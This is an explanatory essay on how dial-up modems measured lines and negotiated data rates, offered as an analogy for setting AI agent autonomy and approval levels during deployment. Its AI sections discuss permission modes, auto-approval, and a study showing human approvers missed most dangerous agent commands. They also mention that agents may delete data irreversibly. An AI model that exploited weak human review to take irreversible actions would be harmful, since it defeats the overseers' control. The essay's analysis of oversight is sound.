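# Modem Rate Negotiation as a Precedent for Setting AI Autonomy During Deployment

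## Limits set at design time and limits found in use

Modem rate negotiation is how two dial-up modems settle the speed at which they exchange data on a telephone call. A dial-up modem turns computer data into sounds that a telephone line can carry, and a second modem at the far end turns the sounds back into data. Telephone companies had built their lines for speech, and the lines varied, so a manufacturer could state a modem's top speed but not the speed a customer would get. The modems measured the line when the call began and picked a speed to suit it. Organisations that deploy AI systems now face a comparable choice, because they must decide how much a system may do before a person checks it, without knowing in advance how reliable it will be in its new setting.

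Two modems that follow V.34, a standard the International Telecommunication Union adopted in 1994, might connect at 28,800 bits per second (bit/s) on one line. If the owner moves one modem to a house across town and dials the same number, the pair might connect at 19,200 bit/s. Both speeds are ordinary. A support article, *Modem Speed and Modulation Change During a Connection*, gives the range for two V.34 modems as 2,400 to 28,800 bit/s, in steps of 2,400. The designers knew all the possible speeds but could not have predicted which one the modems would use from either house.

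The same can happen with an AI agent that repairs software. Its changes might nearly always work in one company's code base, so that staff come to accept them after a glance, while the same agent, running the same model, breaks something every week at another company. Its developer could not have told either company which result to expect.

Even the modem designers' general forecast was of limited use to a particular customer. Walsh, who sat on the ITU committee and worked for the modem maker U.S. Robotics, reported in *V.34* (1994) that tests showed 28,800 bit/s was achievable on a high percentage of dial-up calls. Most of the committee had first thought that speed a stretch. A later U.S. Robotics support page, *Tips for High Speed Connections*, told customers that very few people could reach a consistent 28,800, and that 21,600, 24,000 and 26,400 were common. Both statements may be true,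 since reaching a speed on one call is easier than holding it on all of them. The page advised anyone stuck at a low speed to try another number, wall socket or line and see what happened.

A connection's speed depended on the combination of modem, line and far end. According to *modem woes*, one tester saw speeds from 21,600 to 28,800 bit/s from modems with a Rockwell chip set, and such modems gave inconsistent speeds even under laboratory conditions. For *Sep 98 V.90 check* (1998), a tester tried four modems of a newer standard on two lines from different telephone exchanges, calling four types of server, and still warned readers that the telephone company's routing might give them different results.

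### Why a faster signal needs a cleaner line

A modem sends data as a rapid series of symbols. Each symbol is a short stretch of tone, and the modem picks its strength and timing from a fixed set of combinations. Engineers draw this set as points on a plane and call it a constellation. A symbol carries two bits when the constellation has 4 points and four bits when it has 16. In general, *b* bits need at least 2^*b* points. The data rate is the number of symbols per second multiplied by the bits in each. According to Walsh, successive standards reached 2,400 bit/s with 600 symbols a second at four bits each, 14,400 with 2,400 symbols at six bits, and 28,800, in V.34, with 3,200 symbols at nine bits.

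If both calls in the example run at 3,200 symbols a second, the good line carries nine bits per symbol and the poor line six, which requires at least 512 points on the good line and 64 on the poor one. Real constellations are larger than the minimum. 3am Systems' *V.34 handshake & modulation* lists 1,408 points for 28,800 bit/s at 3,000 symbols a second, where the minimum is about 776. The extra points provide error protection and allow an arrangement that keeps the average signal power down.

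Every line adds noise, which is unwanted signal such as hiss or interference. A symbol sent as one point therefore arrives slightly off it, and the receiver picks the nearest legitimate point. If noise has pushed the symbol more than halfway towards a neighbouring point, the receiver picks the wrong one and gets some of the bits wrong. The share of bits that arrive wrong is the bit error rate. At 28,800 bit/s, a bit error rate of one in 100,000 means an error about every three and a half seconds. Some modems used this rate to set their speed. The manual *AT Commands* describes one that slows down when the error rate exceeds an allowed value.

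Spreading a modem's points further apart protects against noise but takes more power, which the telephone network limits. Extra points therefore have to fit into the same area. Each extra bit per symbol doubles the number of points and halves the area around each one, which reduces the spacing by a factor of √2 and halves the noise power the modem can tolerate. The ratio of signal power to noise power must then be about twice as high. Engineers measure this ratio in decibels (dB), where a doubling is about 3 dB and a tenfold increase is exactly 10 dB.

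In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how far this can go. For a channel with evenly spread random noise, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bit/s, W the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the range of frequencies that the line carries), and S/N the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Below C, a sufficiently elaborate code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, no code can. With 3,200 Hz of bandwidth and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, S/N is 1,000, the logarithm is about 9.97, and C comes to about 31,900 bit/s. At 20 dB the same bandwidth gives only about 21,300.

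The formula can also be solved for the minimum signal-to-noise ratio each house's connection needs. At 3,200 Hz, that minimum is 27.1 dB for 28,800 bit/s and 18.0 dB for 19,200 bit/s, though actual modems need more. With the same signal power, the gap of about 9 dB means the slower line could have roughly eight times as much noise power as the faster one and still carry its call.

A modem's designer can set the available rates, the constellations and the top speed in advance, but cannot control the line's bandwidth or noise. Everything else depends on measuring the line, which V.34 modems do with test tones in the first seconds of the call. Current mobile networks use the same idea. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a function called link adaptation, which chooses how densely to pack each transmission according to the state of the radio link while holding errors to a set target.

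There is no equivalent of Shannon's formula for calculating the greatest autonomy an AI agent can have in a workplace from two measurements of that workplace, so any level found in use has to come from watching the agent work.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A tool permission is a setting that controls which tools, files or networks the agent may use. Human approval means the agent stops before an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it.

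An agent's reliability depends heavily on where it works. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,865 programming problems from 41 repositories, which hold each project's code and its history. A model had to change the code so that it passed tests that people had reviewed. In some repositories every model solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while in others some models solved more than 50%. Those models are now old, and scores have risen a great deal. *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists a score of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, as reported by its developer. It also lists a best result of about 59 to 61% in runs by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, though Scale AI had not yet tested the newest models. These averages don't show how much results still vary between repositories.

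*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) provides similar evidence from real projects. It examined about 26,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents opened in 392 public repositories in late 2024 and the first seven months of 2025. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long a request waited for an answer, even after adjustment for the agent, the change and the project's visible features. In a matched set of 280 repositories, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for people's. However, waiting time measures how a project handles an agent's work, and a slow answer doesn't prove that the code is bad. Most of the repositories also used only one agent, so differences between agents may account for part of the result. Russo suggests that a fixed trial in the target repository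 would predict later trouble, such as reversed changes, better than a benchmark score does. Such a trial would closely resemble a modem's opening measurement, but the hypothesis is still untested.

Counting an agent's errors is also harder than counting wrong bits, because a received bit either matches the one sent or it doesn't, while a sound solution to an agent's task can take more than one form. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem statement, without the added requirements and interface details, its score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attributed the drop largely to the tests, which accepted a narrow range of solutions and could fail other sound work.

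An agent's capability is what the model can do, its permission is what it may access, and its autonomy is how long it acts without review. An autonomy level is one step on an ordered scale of what the agent may do without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools may stop to ask its user at every step.

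Current products separate these controls. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a sandbox controls which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network, while an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. One preset lets Codex edit files in its workspace but requires it to ask before going further. Another combination removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Users can switch modes mid-session, and Anthropic's Claude Code lets them do so with a keystroke, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. An operator can therefore change permission and autonomy at once, but can change capability only by switching models. Similarly, a modem's hardware stayed the same throughout a call while its rate could change.

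People already find autonomy levels informally, through use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they get. That may be right, but giving a model more autonomy is evidence that users trust it more, and trust is a less precise guide to how much autonomy it can handle than an error count.

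Lowering an agent's autonomy does not make it safer as reliably as lowering a modem's rate protects its data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Even so, requiring human approval improves safety only to the extent that people examine what they approve.

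### The question and the status of the analogy

The question is **under what conditions the maximum safe level of autonomy may be discovered in use**. A level is "safe" here if errors at that level are rare enough and mild enough for the work in hand. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions and permissions within which it meets that standard. An outer limit is a bound that someone fixes before deployment and that no result in use may raise. Modems also had an outer limit. The edition of V.34 from ITU (1998) stops at 33,600 bit/s, and a V.34 modem went no faster even on a perfect line. So the question is whether experience in use is a sound way to find the right level below the outer limit.

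Using the history of modems to decide how to set AI autonomy is an argument by analogy between two literatures that have developed separately. No published work appears to develop the comparison. Chen (2026), in *Agent-Native Metamorphic Communication Fabric*, instead applies AI autonomy to communications. An AI agent tunes a radio link, with three levels of autonomy that range from adjusting parameters to replacing the form of the signal. The closest work is *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026), in which agents request wider bounds and a supervisor grants them after repeated success in similar cases. The supervisor considers trust, performance and risk, whereas a modem relied on a measured signal-to-noise ratio. The broader idea of adjusting a machine's autonomy to suit its circumstances is older, and *Test Agents* (2018) lists several names for it, including adjustable autonomy and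 sliding autonomy.

Modem rate negotiation offers a procedure that worked and a list of the circumstances that let it work. When a modem tried too high a rate, some data was garbled, but the errors showed within seconds and the sender could transmit the data again. An agent that guesses wrong may permanently delete a customer's records. How often agents take irreversible actions is partly an empirical question. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public service and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

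## How a modem measures a line and chooses its first rate

Two V.34 modems settle their first rate before either sends user data. The ITU's 1998 V.34 standard divides this start-up into four phases. The modems first confirm that both support V.34, then measure the line with test tones, then adjust their receivers to it, and finally agree on a rate.

### Phase 1: finding a common standard

A calling modem has no advance information about the machine at the other end, which might be a much older modem or a fax machine. The answering machine stays silent for at least 200 milliseconds and then sends an answer tone. A modem that can use V.34 varies the strength of this tone in a regular pattern. If the calling modem detects a plain tone instead, it switches to the start-up procedure of another standard, such as V.32bis (1991), which has a top speed of 14,400 bit/s.

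If the calling modem detects the patterned tone, it sends a call menu, a short message listing the kinds of connection it can make. The answering modem replies with a joint menu of the kinds both can make. Each modem waits for at least two identical copies of the other's menu before continuing. According to 3am Systems, both menus are sent using V.21, a much older standard for 300 bit/s. Neither modem has measured the line yet, so the menus list only the connections the two could make if the line were good enough.

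### Phase 2: a slow channel for the negotiation

In Phase 2, the modems first exchange messages called INFO0, which describe each modem in more detail. Every V.34 modem can send 2,400, 3,000 or 3,200 symbols a second, and INFO0 shows whether it also has the optional rates of 2,743, 2,800 and 3,429. One bit rules out transmission at 3,429 where national regulations forbid it.

Modems send all INFO messages at 600 bit/s, however fast they will later run. The sender reverses the phase of a steady tone to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. The receiver only has to detect whether the phase reversed, which it can do despite heavy noise and without first adjusting to the line.

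Each message also carries a 16-bit checksum. The sender treats the contents as a binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division on the received contents, and a different remainder shows that noise has damaged the message. The check would miss random damage about once in 65,536 times. If either modem fails to receive an intact INFO0, both resend their INFO0 messages until a bit in the message confirms that the other modem's copy arrived intact.

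The designers had good reason to protect the few negotiation bits more heavily than the data. The sender can repeat a damaged block of data, but if noise damaged the negotiation, one modem might send at 24,000 bit/s while the other tried to receive at 16,800. Nothing would then get through, not even a message to correct the mistake. The negotiation therefore needs a channel that works on lines too poor for fast data.

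That protection takes very little time. Measurement results are short, as Eyuboglu and Dong (1990) pointed out in *Line Probing Mechanism*, a patent for the modem maker Codex that anticipated much of V.34's procedure. A modem can therefore send them quickly even by a slow, robust method that needs no long training. Their design used 300 bit/s and a simpler error check. V.34's longest INFO message has 109 bits and takes less than a fifth of a second to send.

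The modems next measure how long a signal takes to reach the far end and return. The answering modem flips the phase of a tone, and the calling modem flips the phase of its own tone 40 ms after it detects the change. The answering modem subtracts the 40 ms from the time it waited, and the calling modem then makes a similar measurement. Many later time limits are a fixed period plus the round-trip delay, so that a satellite call doesn't fail merely because replies arrive late.

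### The probing tones

The answering modem now sends the probing signal while the calling modem measures it, and then they swap. Taking turns keeps a modem's own echo out of the measurement.

The signal consists of 21 tones sent together at equal strength. They lie at multiples of 150 Hz from 150 to 3,750 Hz, leaving out 900, 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400 Hz. In the first part, called L1, the modem sends the tones for 160 ms at four times its normal power (6 dB higher). In the second part, L2, it sends the same tones at normal power, and the other modem may measure them for up to 500 ms. The whole test takes about two-thirds of a second in each direction.

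The standard specifies the tones exactly, so the receiver can attribute any change in them to the line. If the tone at 3,300 Hz arrives much weaker than the one at 1,050 Hz, the line is suppressing high frequencies. This affects the choice of symbol rate, because sending more symbols a second requires a wider band of frequencies.

The receiver also has to separate the tones from the noise. *Apparatus and method for determining a symbol rate and a carrier frequency* (Goodson, Gusler and colleagues, 1998), a Motorola patent, describes a modem that measures noise between the tones, at frequencies where the other modem sends nothing. To estimate the noise at the 1,500 Hz tone, it might average the power at 1,425 and 1,575 Hz. It averages 8 readings of L1 and 32 of L2 to reduce the effect of any single burst of noise.

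Eyuboglu and Dong used the fact that the probing signal repeats. If R₁ to R_N are a tone's measured values in N successive repetitions, each recording both strength and phase, then

noise power ≈ (1/N) Σ|Rᵢ|² − |(1/N) ΣRᵢ|²

The first term is the average power received at that frequency. The second is the power in the part that stays the same in every repetition, which must be the tone itself. The remainder is the power in the part that changes, and the estimate improves as N grows. Some telephone equipment shifts every frequency slightly, which makes identical repetitions look different. The modem has to estimate and remove this shift, or it would count the shift as noise and choose too low a rate.

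The receiver needs to measure distortion as well as noise. A line may distort loud signals, for instance by flattening their peaks, which creates energy at frequencies the sender never used. Eyuboglu and Dong therefore left out some of their tones and used the power that arrived in the gaps as a rough measure of the distortion.

The need to find such distortion also explains why L1 is so loud. In *Modem line probing signal techniques*, Walsh and Parizhsky write that a data signal occasionally peaks 10 to 12 dB above its average power. A brief sample might contain too few of these peaks to show how the line handles them. The 21 tones, with their phases set as the patent recommends, combine into a wave that peaks about 4 dB above its average at least 18 times in each repetition. Raising the power by 6 dB brings those peaks to the level of the data signal's rare ones. L1 contains 24 repetitions,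 so the line carries more than 400 such peaks in 160 ms. Walsh and Parizhsky add that L1 lasts long enough to measure a tone's strength to within 0.4 dB with 95% confidence.

L1 therefore tests the line more harshly than normal traffic would, in the area where a short sample of that traffic would reveal least. Trying out an AI agent on a week of routine work has the same weakness as such a sample, because the rare and demanding cases may not come up.

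Comparing L1 with L2 also helps the receiver tell whether a line is partly digital. On an ordinary analogue line, a signal 6 dB stronger has a signal-to-noise ratio about 6 dB higher, because the noise stays the same. But telephone companies often convert calls into numbers for part of the journey, and the rounding errors in that conversion tend to grow with the signal. If the two ratios were within about 3 dB of each other, the modem that Goodson and colleagues designed treated the line as partly digital. Further tests identified the type of conversion. For one type, which compresses the call, the modem ruled out the two highest symbol rates, whatever the measured ratio. The inventors found these thresholds by experiment and warned that other modems might need different ones.

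### From measurements to a projected rate

V.34 has eleven combinations of symbol rate and carrier frequency, the frequency on which the modem centres its signal. Each combination uses a slightly different band. At 3,200 symbols a second with a carrier of 1,829 Hz, for example, the band runs from 229 to 3,429 Hz and contains 17 of the 21 tones.

Goodson and colleagues' modem calculated a single ratio for each combination, in effect by averaging the ratios, in decibels, of the tones in that combination's band. A weak patch at the edge of a band could therefore lower the ratio without automatically ruling the band out. The modem then compared the ratio with a stored table of the minimum needed for each data rate and chose the highest rate whose minimum the line met.

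The minimum depends on how many errors the user will accept, so someone has to decide that before a measurement can determine a suitable rate. Eyuboglu and Dong's table took the user's error requirement as an input, along with the measured ratio, the distortion and the strength of the received signal. They expected manufacturers to fill in the table partly from experiments with each type of modem.

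The calling modem sends its results in a message called INFO1c. For each of the six symbol rates, the message gives the better carrier frequency, a filter setting to offset the line's distortion, and a projected maximum data rate. The data rate is a whole number from 0 to 14, in units of 2,400 bit/s, and 0 means that the symbol rate cannot be used. The answering modem replies with INFO1a, which selects a symbol rate for each direction and gives a projected maximum data rate for the direction it measured.

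Both messages also contain the measured frequency shift. If a modem cannot measure the shift to within 0.25 Hz, it must send a special value that means the other modem should ignore the field. This lets the modem report that the measurement failed instead of sending a doubtful figure as if it were sound.

Throughout this phase, the receiving modem measures the line and the sending modem adapts to the result. The sender cannot measure the line itself because its signal picks up noise only after leaving it. The ITU standard specifies the tones and the format of the results, but lets the manufacturer decide how to calculate the results from the tones. Two modems can therefore follow the standard and still choose different rates on the same line, as some of the testers' results suggest.

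The equivalent for an AI agent would be to rely on whoever receives and checks its work, rather than on the agent's own confidence or its developer's benchmark scores. But the comparison has a serious limit. A modem's receiver can assess the line accurately because it has an exact description of what the sender transmitted, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work often has no correct answer to compare it with.

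### Phases 3 and 4: training the receivers and exchanging limits

In Phase 3 each modem adjusts its receiver's equalizer and echo canceller. The equalizer is a filter that reverses the line's distortion, so that each symbol arrives close to its intended point. The echo canceller removes the part of the modem's own signal that leaks back into its receiver. Both modems will send at the same time over one pair of wires, and this echo can be stronger than the signal from the far end.

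The answering modem transmits first. It sends a fixed pattern of 48 symbols six times, then at least 512 symbols of a known training signal, while the calling modem stays silent and adjusts its equalizer. The silence also lets the answering modem train its echo canceller, since almost everything it receives then is its own echo. The two modems then switch roles.

In Phase 4 both modems send at once, as they will during the call. Each can continue the training signal for about two seconds while the other's receiver finishes adjusting. By this stage a receiver can compare the known training symbols with the points it received, which gives better evidence than the tones did.

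Each modem then sends a modulation parameter (MP) message. It contains a maximum data rate for each direction, a list of the rates the modem supports and has enabled, and a bit that shows whether the modem can use different rates in the two directions. The final rate depends on these messages. The projection from Phase 2 mainly helped select the symbol rate and carrier.

MP messages are sent faster than INFO messages but are far more robust than data, because they use a constellation of only 4 or 16 points. The receiving modem chooses which. With 4 points, each symbol carries two bits, compared with an average of 7.5 for data at 24,000 bit/s and 3,200 symbols a second. That 5.5-bit difference lets the 4-point message withstand about 45 times as much noise as the data, ignoring error-correcting codes. Each MP message has a checksum, and a modem sets an acknowledgement bit once it has received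 the other modem's message.

After the acknowledgements, each modem sends a marker of 20 ones, then one frame of test data at the agreed rate, and then user data. If the marker does not arrive in time, the modems retrain.

### The rule for choosing the rate

Each modem has now sent two maximum rates, one for each direction. If either modem requires the same rate both ways, both follow this rule:

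data rate = the highest rate switched on in both modems that is no greater than any of the four maximums

If both modems can use different rates in the two directions, they apply the rule to each direction separately, using the two maximums for that direction.

Both modems have the same numbers and follow the same rule, so they reach the same answer and need no further message to confirm it. Eyuboglu and Dong had made this point about their own design. The modems don't average their limits or bargain over them. Either can lower the rate, but neither can raise it above the other's limit.

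Giving the lower limit priority makes sense because a rate that is too high can delay a file more than one that is too low. At too high a rate, the data arrives full of errors and the sender has to repeat much of it. The modem with the lower limit may also have detected something the other could not measure, such as noise at its own end of the line. The drawback is that a modem that is badly designed or sets its limit too low slows down every call it takes part in.

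Eyuboglu and Dong allowed an exception to this caution by letting a user set a minimum rate as well as a maximum. If the line could not support the minimum, the modem selected it anyway and set a flag to show that the rate did not meet the error requirement. A user could also force a particular rate by making the minimum and maximum equal. The limit was then once again chosen in advance instead of measured, and the measurement affected only whether the modem set the flag.

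### An example with two line measurements

A simplified calculation converts the measured signal-to-noise ratio into a rate. It subtracts 6 dB from the ratio and then applies Shannon's formula, using the symbol rate as the bandwidth and assuming that the ratio is the same across the band. The subtraction is partly for imperfect coding and partly for margin, the amount by which the chosen setting stays below what the measurement suggests is possible. The 6 dB is a round figure for illustration, and actual modems used tables based on experiments.

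Suppose the calling modem measures a ratio of 30 dB on the signal from the answering modem. Taking off 6 dB leaves 24 dB, which means that the signal has about 251 times the power of the noise. At 3,200 symbols a second the limit is then

3,200 × log₂(1 + 251) ≈ 25,500 bit/s

The next step below that is 24,000 bit/s, so the calling modem projects that rate. It calculates the other entries in its INFO1c message the same way. In this example, the signal fades too sharply at the edge of the band for the modem to use 3,429 symbols a second.

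| Symbols per second | Calculated limit (bit/s) | Number in INFO1c | Projected maximum (bit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 19,100 | 7 | 16,800 |
| 2,743 | 21,900 | 9 | 21,600 |
| 2,800 | 22,300 | 9 | 21,600 |
| 3,000 | 23,900 | 9 | 21,600 |
| 3,200 | 25,500 | 10 | 24,000 |
| 3,429 | – | 0 | cannot be used |

Rounding down adds a further margin, which depends on how far the projected rate is above the rate it is rounded down to. At 3,000 symbols a second, the line falls just short of 24,000 bits per second, so rounding down removes almost a whole step. At 3,200, the signal-to-noise ratio could fall by about 1.4 dB before the projection dropped to 21,600.

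If the answering modem measures only 22 dB in the opposite direction, taking off 6 dB leaves 16 dB. That is a power ratio of about 40, which gives a limit of about 17,100 bit/s at 3,200 symbols a second and a projected rate of 16,800. A reading about 0.3 dB lower would have given 14,400, so small differences in measurement can produce different speeds on two calls over the same line.

If the limits remain the same after training, and both modems can use different rates in each direction, the calling modem receives at 24,000 bit/s and sends at 16,800. If either modem requires equal rates, both directions run at 16,800, and the faster direction loses 30% of its speed. U.S. Robotics advised customers who rarely connected above 19,200 to check the line, so a customer who regularly got 16,800 would have had reason to do so.

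### The earlier V.32bis exchange and cleardown

V.32bis modems could change only the number of bits in each symbol. 3am Systems' *V.32/V.32bis handshake & modulation* gives a fixed rate of 2,400 symbols a second and a fixed carrier of 1,800 Hz. The modems sent no probing tones, so a receiver had to judge the line from how well it received the training signal, which the other modem sent at 4,800 bit/s.

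The modems agreed on a rate through three signals, R1, R2 and R3, each a 16-bit pattern that the sender repeated many times. The order of training determined what each signal could contain. The answering modem trained the calling modem's receiver first, then sent R1, a list of the rates it could use. Because the answering modem had not yet received any training signal, R1 could reflect its equipment but hardly the condition of the line.

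By then the calling modem had received a training signal and could assess the line in one direction. It sent its own training signal, followed by R2, which listed only rates from R1 and could omit any that seemed too fast for the line. The answering modem, which could now assess the other direction, sent a second training signal and then R3, which selected the final rate from those that remained. The calling modem confirmed the choice with a single 16-bit pattern called E.

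For instance, R1 might offer every rate up to 14,400 bit/s. If the calling modem found the line too noisy for 14,400, R2 would stop at 12,000. If the answering modem then found the line worse in its own direction, R3 could select 9,600. Each modem could remove rates from the list but not restore them, so the lower limit prevailed. V.32bis modems also negotiated at a lower speed than they used for most data, and their receivers assessed the line. V.34 kept these features but replaced almost everything about the measurement, which suggests that the features did not depend on one generation of equipment.

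Either V.32bis modem could also reject every rate if it found that none would work well enough. The calling modem would then use R2 to request a cleardown, an orderly end to the call, and the answering modem would use R3. V.34 modems can end a call in a similar way at any time after data transfer begins. One modem sends MP messages requesting a rate of zero in both directions, the other acknowledges them, and both hang up. An ordinary MP message gives each maximum rate as a number from 1 to 14, so a zero cannot be a request for a slower rate.

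## How a modem changes its rate during a call

Two modems agree on a rate that suits the line during the few seconds of start-up, but a call can last for hours. In *Data modem with adaptive synchronized speed change*, a patent for the modem maker Racal, O'Connor, Farias and Fernandez observe that even a leased line, which a customer rents permanently, may vary in quality from day to day. They list weather and time of day among the things that affect how fast a line can run. A modem that kept its first rate would garble data when the line got worse and waste capacity when it improved.

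### Retrain and rate renegotiation

V.34 gives modems two ways to respond. The first, a retrain, repeats most of the start-up procedure during the call. The modem that starts the retrain stops accepting data from its computer, goes silent for about 70 ms and then sends a steady tone. Once the other modem has detected the tone for 50 ms, it stops its own data too. Both then return to the round-trip measurement in Phase 2 and repeat the probing tones, the receiver training and the exchange of maximum rates. They can therefore change the symbol rate and carrier frequency as well as the data rate. No user data flows during the retrain, which usually takes several seconds.

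A rate renegotiation changes only the number of bits in each symbol. According to the ITU, either modem can start one at any time during data transfer. It sends a signal of 144 symbols, which takes 45 ms at 3,200 symbols a second, and the other modem answers with the same signal. Either can add about two seconds of training signal if a receiver needs to readjust. The modems then exchange new MP messages on the 4-point constellation and choose the rate by the same rule as at start-up. In V.32bis, each side's signalling takes about 160 symbol intervals, or 67 ms, plus the wait for the other side.

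If a V.34 renegotiation fails, the modems fall back on a retrain, which is slower. The modem that started the renegotiation normally waits 2.5 seconds plus two round trips for the closing marker, and must start a retrain if the marker doesn't arrive.

The better choice depends on how the line has changed. If noise has risen evenly across the band, sending fewer bits per symbol is enough. If the line has started to suppress high frequencies, a lower symbol rate that avoids them may work better, but selecting one requires a retrain. V.34 also describes an optional 200 bit/s side channel that runs alongside the main data. If both modems have it, they can negotiate a new rate without interrupting the user.

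The standards specify these signals in detail but let manufacturers decide when a modem should send them. Two modems with different triggers can still work together, because each must respond when the other starts a change. The triggers appear mainly in patents.

### What a rate that is too high costs

When a modem should change its rate depends on how much harm errors do, and for most users the V.42 error-correction standard reduced that harm to a delay. The sender divides the data into frames and attaches a checksum to each. The receiver recalculates the checksum, and the sender repeats any frame that fails the check. ITU's *Revision to Recommendation V.42 Error-Correcting Procedures for DCEs Using Asynchronous-to-Synchronous Conversion* lists error checking and automatic retransmission among the standard's main characteristics.

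The sender doesn't wait for each frame to be acknowledged before sending the next, so it may have sent several more by the time it receives notice that one was damaged. In the basic procedure, it resends the damaged frame and every unacknowledged frame after it. A manual for the Courier modem, USRobotics' *Handshaking, Error Control, Data Compression, and Throughput*, describes an optional part of V.42 called selective reject, in which the sender resends only the damaged frame.

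If errors fall independently, and *p* is the bit error rate and *n* the number of bits in a frame, then with selective reject

delivered rate = line rate × (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose two V.34 modems are running at 28,800 bit/s and 3,200 symbols a second when the noise rises until 5 bits in every 10,000 arrive wrong. Each step down of 2,400 bit/s removes three-quarters of a bit from each symbol, which lets the receiver tolerate about 2.3 dB more noise. The table shows the effect for frames of 1,000 bits. It assumes evenly spread random noise and ignores the modem's error-protecting code and the space checksums take up. The last column assumes the sender repeats five frames for every damaged one.

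| Line rate (bit/s) | Bit error rate | Frames that arrive intact | Delivered with selective reject (bit/s) | Delivered without it (bit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,800 | 5 in 10,000 | 60.7% | 17,500 | 6,800 |
| 26,400 | 1.8 in 100,000 | 98.2% | 25,900 | 24,200 |
| 24,000 | 7 in 100 million | 99.99% | 24,000 | 24,000 |

With selective reject, a one-megabyte file would take more than seven and a half minutes at 28,800 bit/s and just over five at 26,400. The best rate in the table still produces some errors, but a modem that dropped to 24,000 bit/s to avoid them would transfer less data in the same time.

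More generally, a faster rate delivers more than a clean slower one as long as the share of damaged frames stays below

1 − (slower rate ÷ faster rate)

Dropping from 28,800 to 26,400 bit/s reduces a modem's speed by 8.3%, but dropping from 4,800 to 2,400 bit/s reduces it by 50%. A modem near the bottom of its range should therefore tolerate many more errors before it slows down.

A damaged frame can still pass the check. The usual 16-bit checksum catches every frame of this length that has one, two or three wrong bits, and misses only a tiny fraction of those with more. At 28,800 bit/s in the example, a bad frame would get through perhaps once in a week or two of continuous sending. Bursts of noise would change that figure, but too high a rate still mainly wastes time, which is why a modem could find the highest rate the line supported by trying rates above it.

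### When to slow down and when to speed up

The simplest way to decide when to change rate is to count the frames that the sender has to repeat. *High speed modem*, a patent that describes Racal-Vadic's 9600VP, uses one count for slowing down and another for speeding up. The modem drops to the next lower rate if the sender has to repeat any single frame more than a set number of times. It moves up only on the basis of many frames, using the ratio of repeated frames to frames sent only once. The 9600VP also had an error-control light that turned off briefly at each repeat, so the owner could see how often the modem was repeating frames.

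A modem can test the line by counting frames only while frames are being sent. *Modem for communicating at high speed over voice-grade telephone circuits*, another patent, describes a modem that also checks the filler characters sent when the user has no data to send, so testing continues during quiet periods. If the receiver finds too many errors within a set time, it requests a lower rate over a separate low-speed channel, so the request does not have to travel over the failing channel.

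*Adaptive communication rate modem*, a patent application by Qureshi, Seitz and Wilson that Codex filed in 1984, describes a way to estimate errors from the received symbols. The modem sends data in a code that permits only certain sequences of constellation points. The receiver makes a tentative decision about each symbol immediately and a final decision later, for example after 16 more symbols, when it can tell which permitted sequence fits best. If the two decisions differ, the tentative one was probably wrong.

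A receiving modem can estimate its error rate without a copy of what the other modem sent. It compares its early decision about each symbol with a later one, made after an error-correcting code has ruled out most wrong answers, and uses the share that differ as the estimate. People who review an AI agent's work could similarly compare early judgements with later ones, but an agent's tasks have no such code.

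The Codex modem's procedure for slowing down has several stages:

1. It keeps a running average of the disagreements, samples it every 10 ms, and adds up ten samples to produce a reading every 100 ms.
2. It compares each reading with a threshold. A bad reading adds one to a counter and a good one resets the counter to zero.
3. When the counter reaches a set number of consecutive bad readings, the modem retrains at the same rate.
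4. It lowers the rate only if it has had to start three such retrains within two minutes. The operator can instead choose six within three minutes.

The patent gives no figures for the threshold or the number of consecutive readings. The third step is there because a high error rate can occur either when the line is too noisy for the rate or when the equalizer no longer matches the line. Retraining corrects the equalizer after a short interruption, whereas lowering the rate would leave the modem running slowly with a badly adjusted receiver. The modem lowers the rate only if retraining keeps failing.

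Qureshi and his co-inventors used a different measurement to decide when to speed up. On a good line the two decisions almost never differ, so the count of disagreements is close to zero whether the line is just good enough or far better than it needs to be. In the worked example, a receiver at 24,000 bit/s would get about one wrong bit every nine minutes, too few to show whether 26,400 would work. But the receiver can also measure how far each symbol lands from its ideal point, 3,200 times a second. The Codex modem averages this scatter every 100 ms and requests a higher rate if the average is below a threshold in at least 90% of readings over 8 or 15 minutes.

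An organisation whose AI agent rarely makes a recorded mistake has the same shortage of evidence. It would need some equivalent of scatter, such as how much reviewers correct in work they accept.

*Adaptive rate control for echo cancelling modem* (Sridhar, Payton and Bargoot, 1991) adapts the Codex method to V.32, the standard before V.32bis. Racal's design is broadly similar. All three designs require evidence over a much longer period to raise the rate than to lower it.

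| Design | Evidence for a lower rate | Evidence for a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | 3 retrains in 2 minutes, or 6 in 3 minutes | Low scatter in 90% of readings over 8 or 15 minutes |
| O'Connor and colleagues | 4 retrains in 1 minute, or 6 in 15 minutes | Good average signal quality over 8, 15, 60 or 120 minutes |
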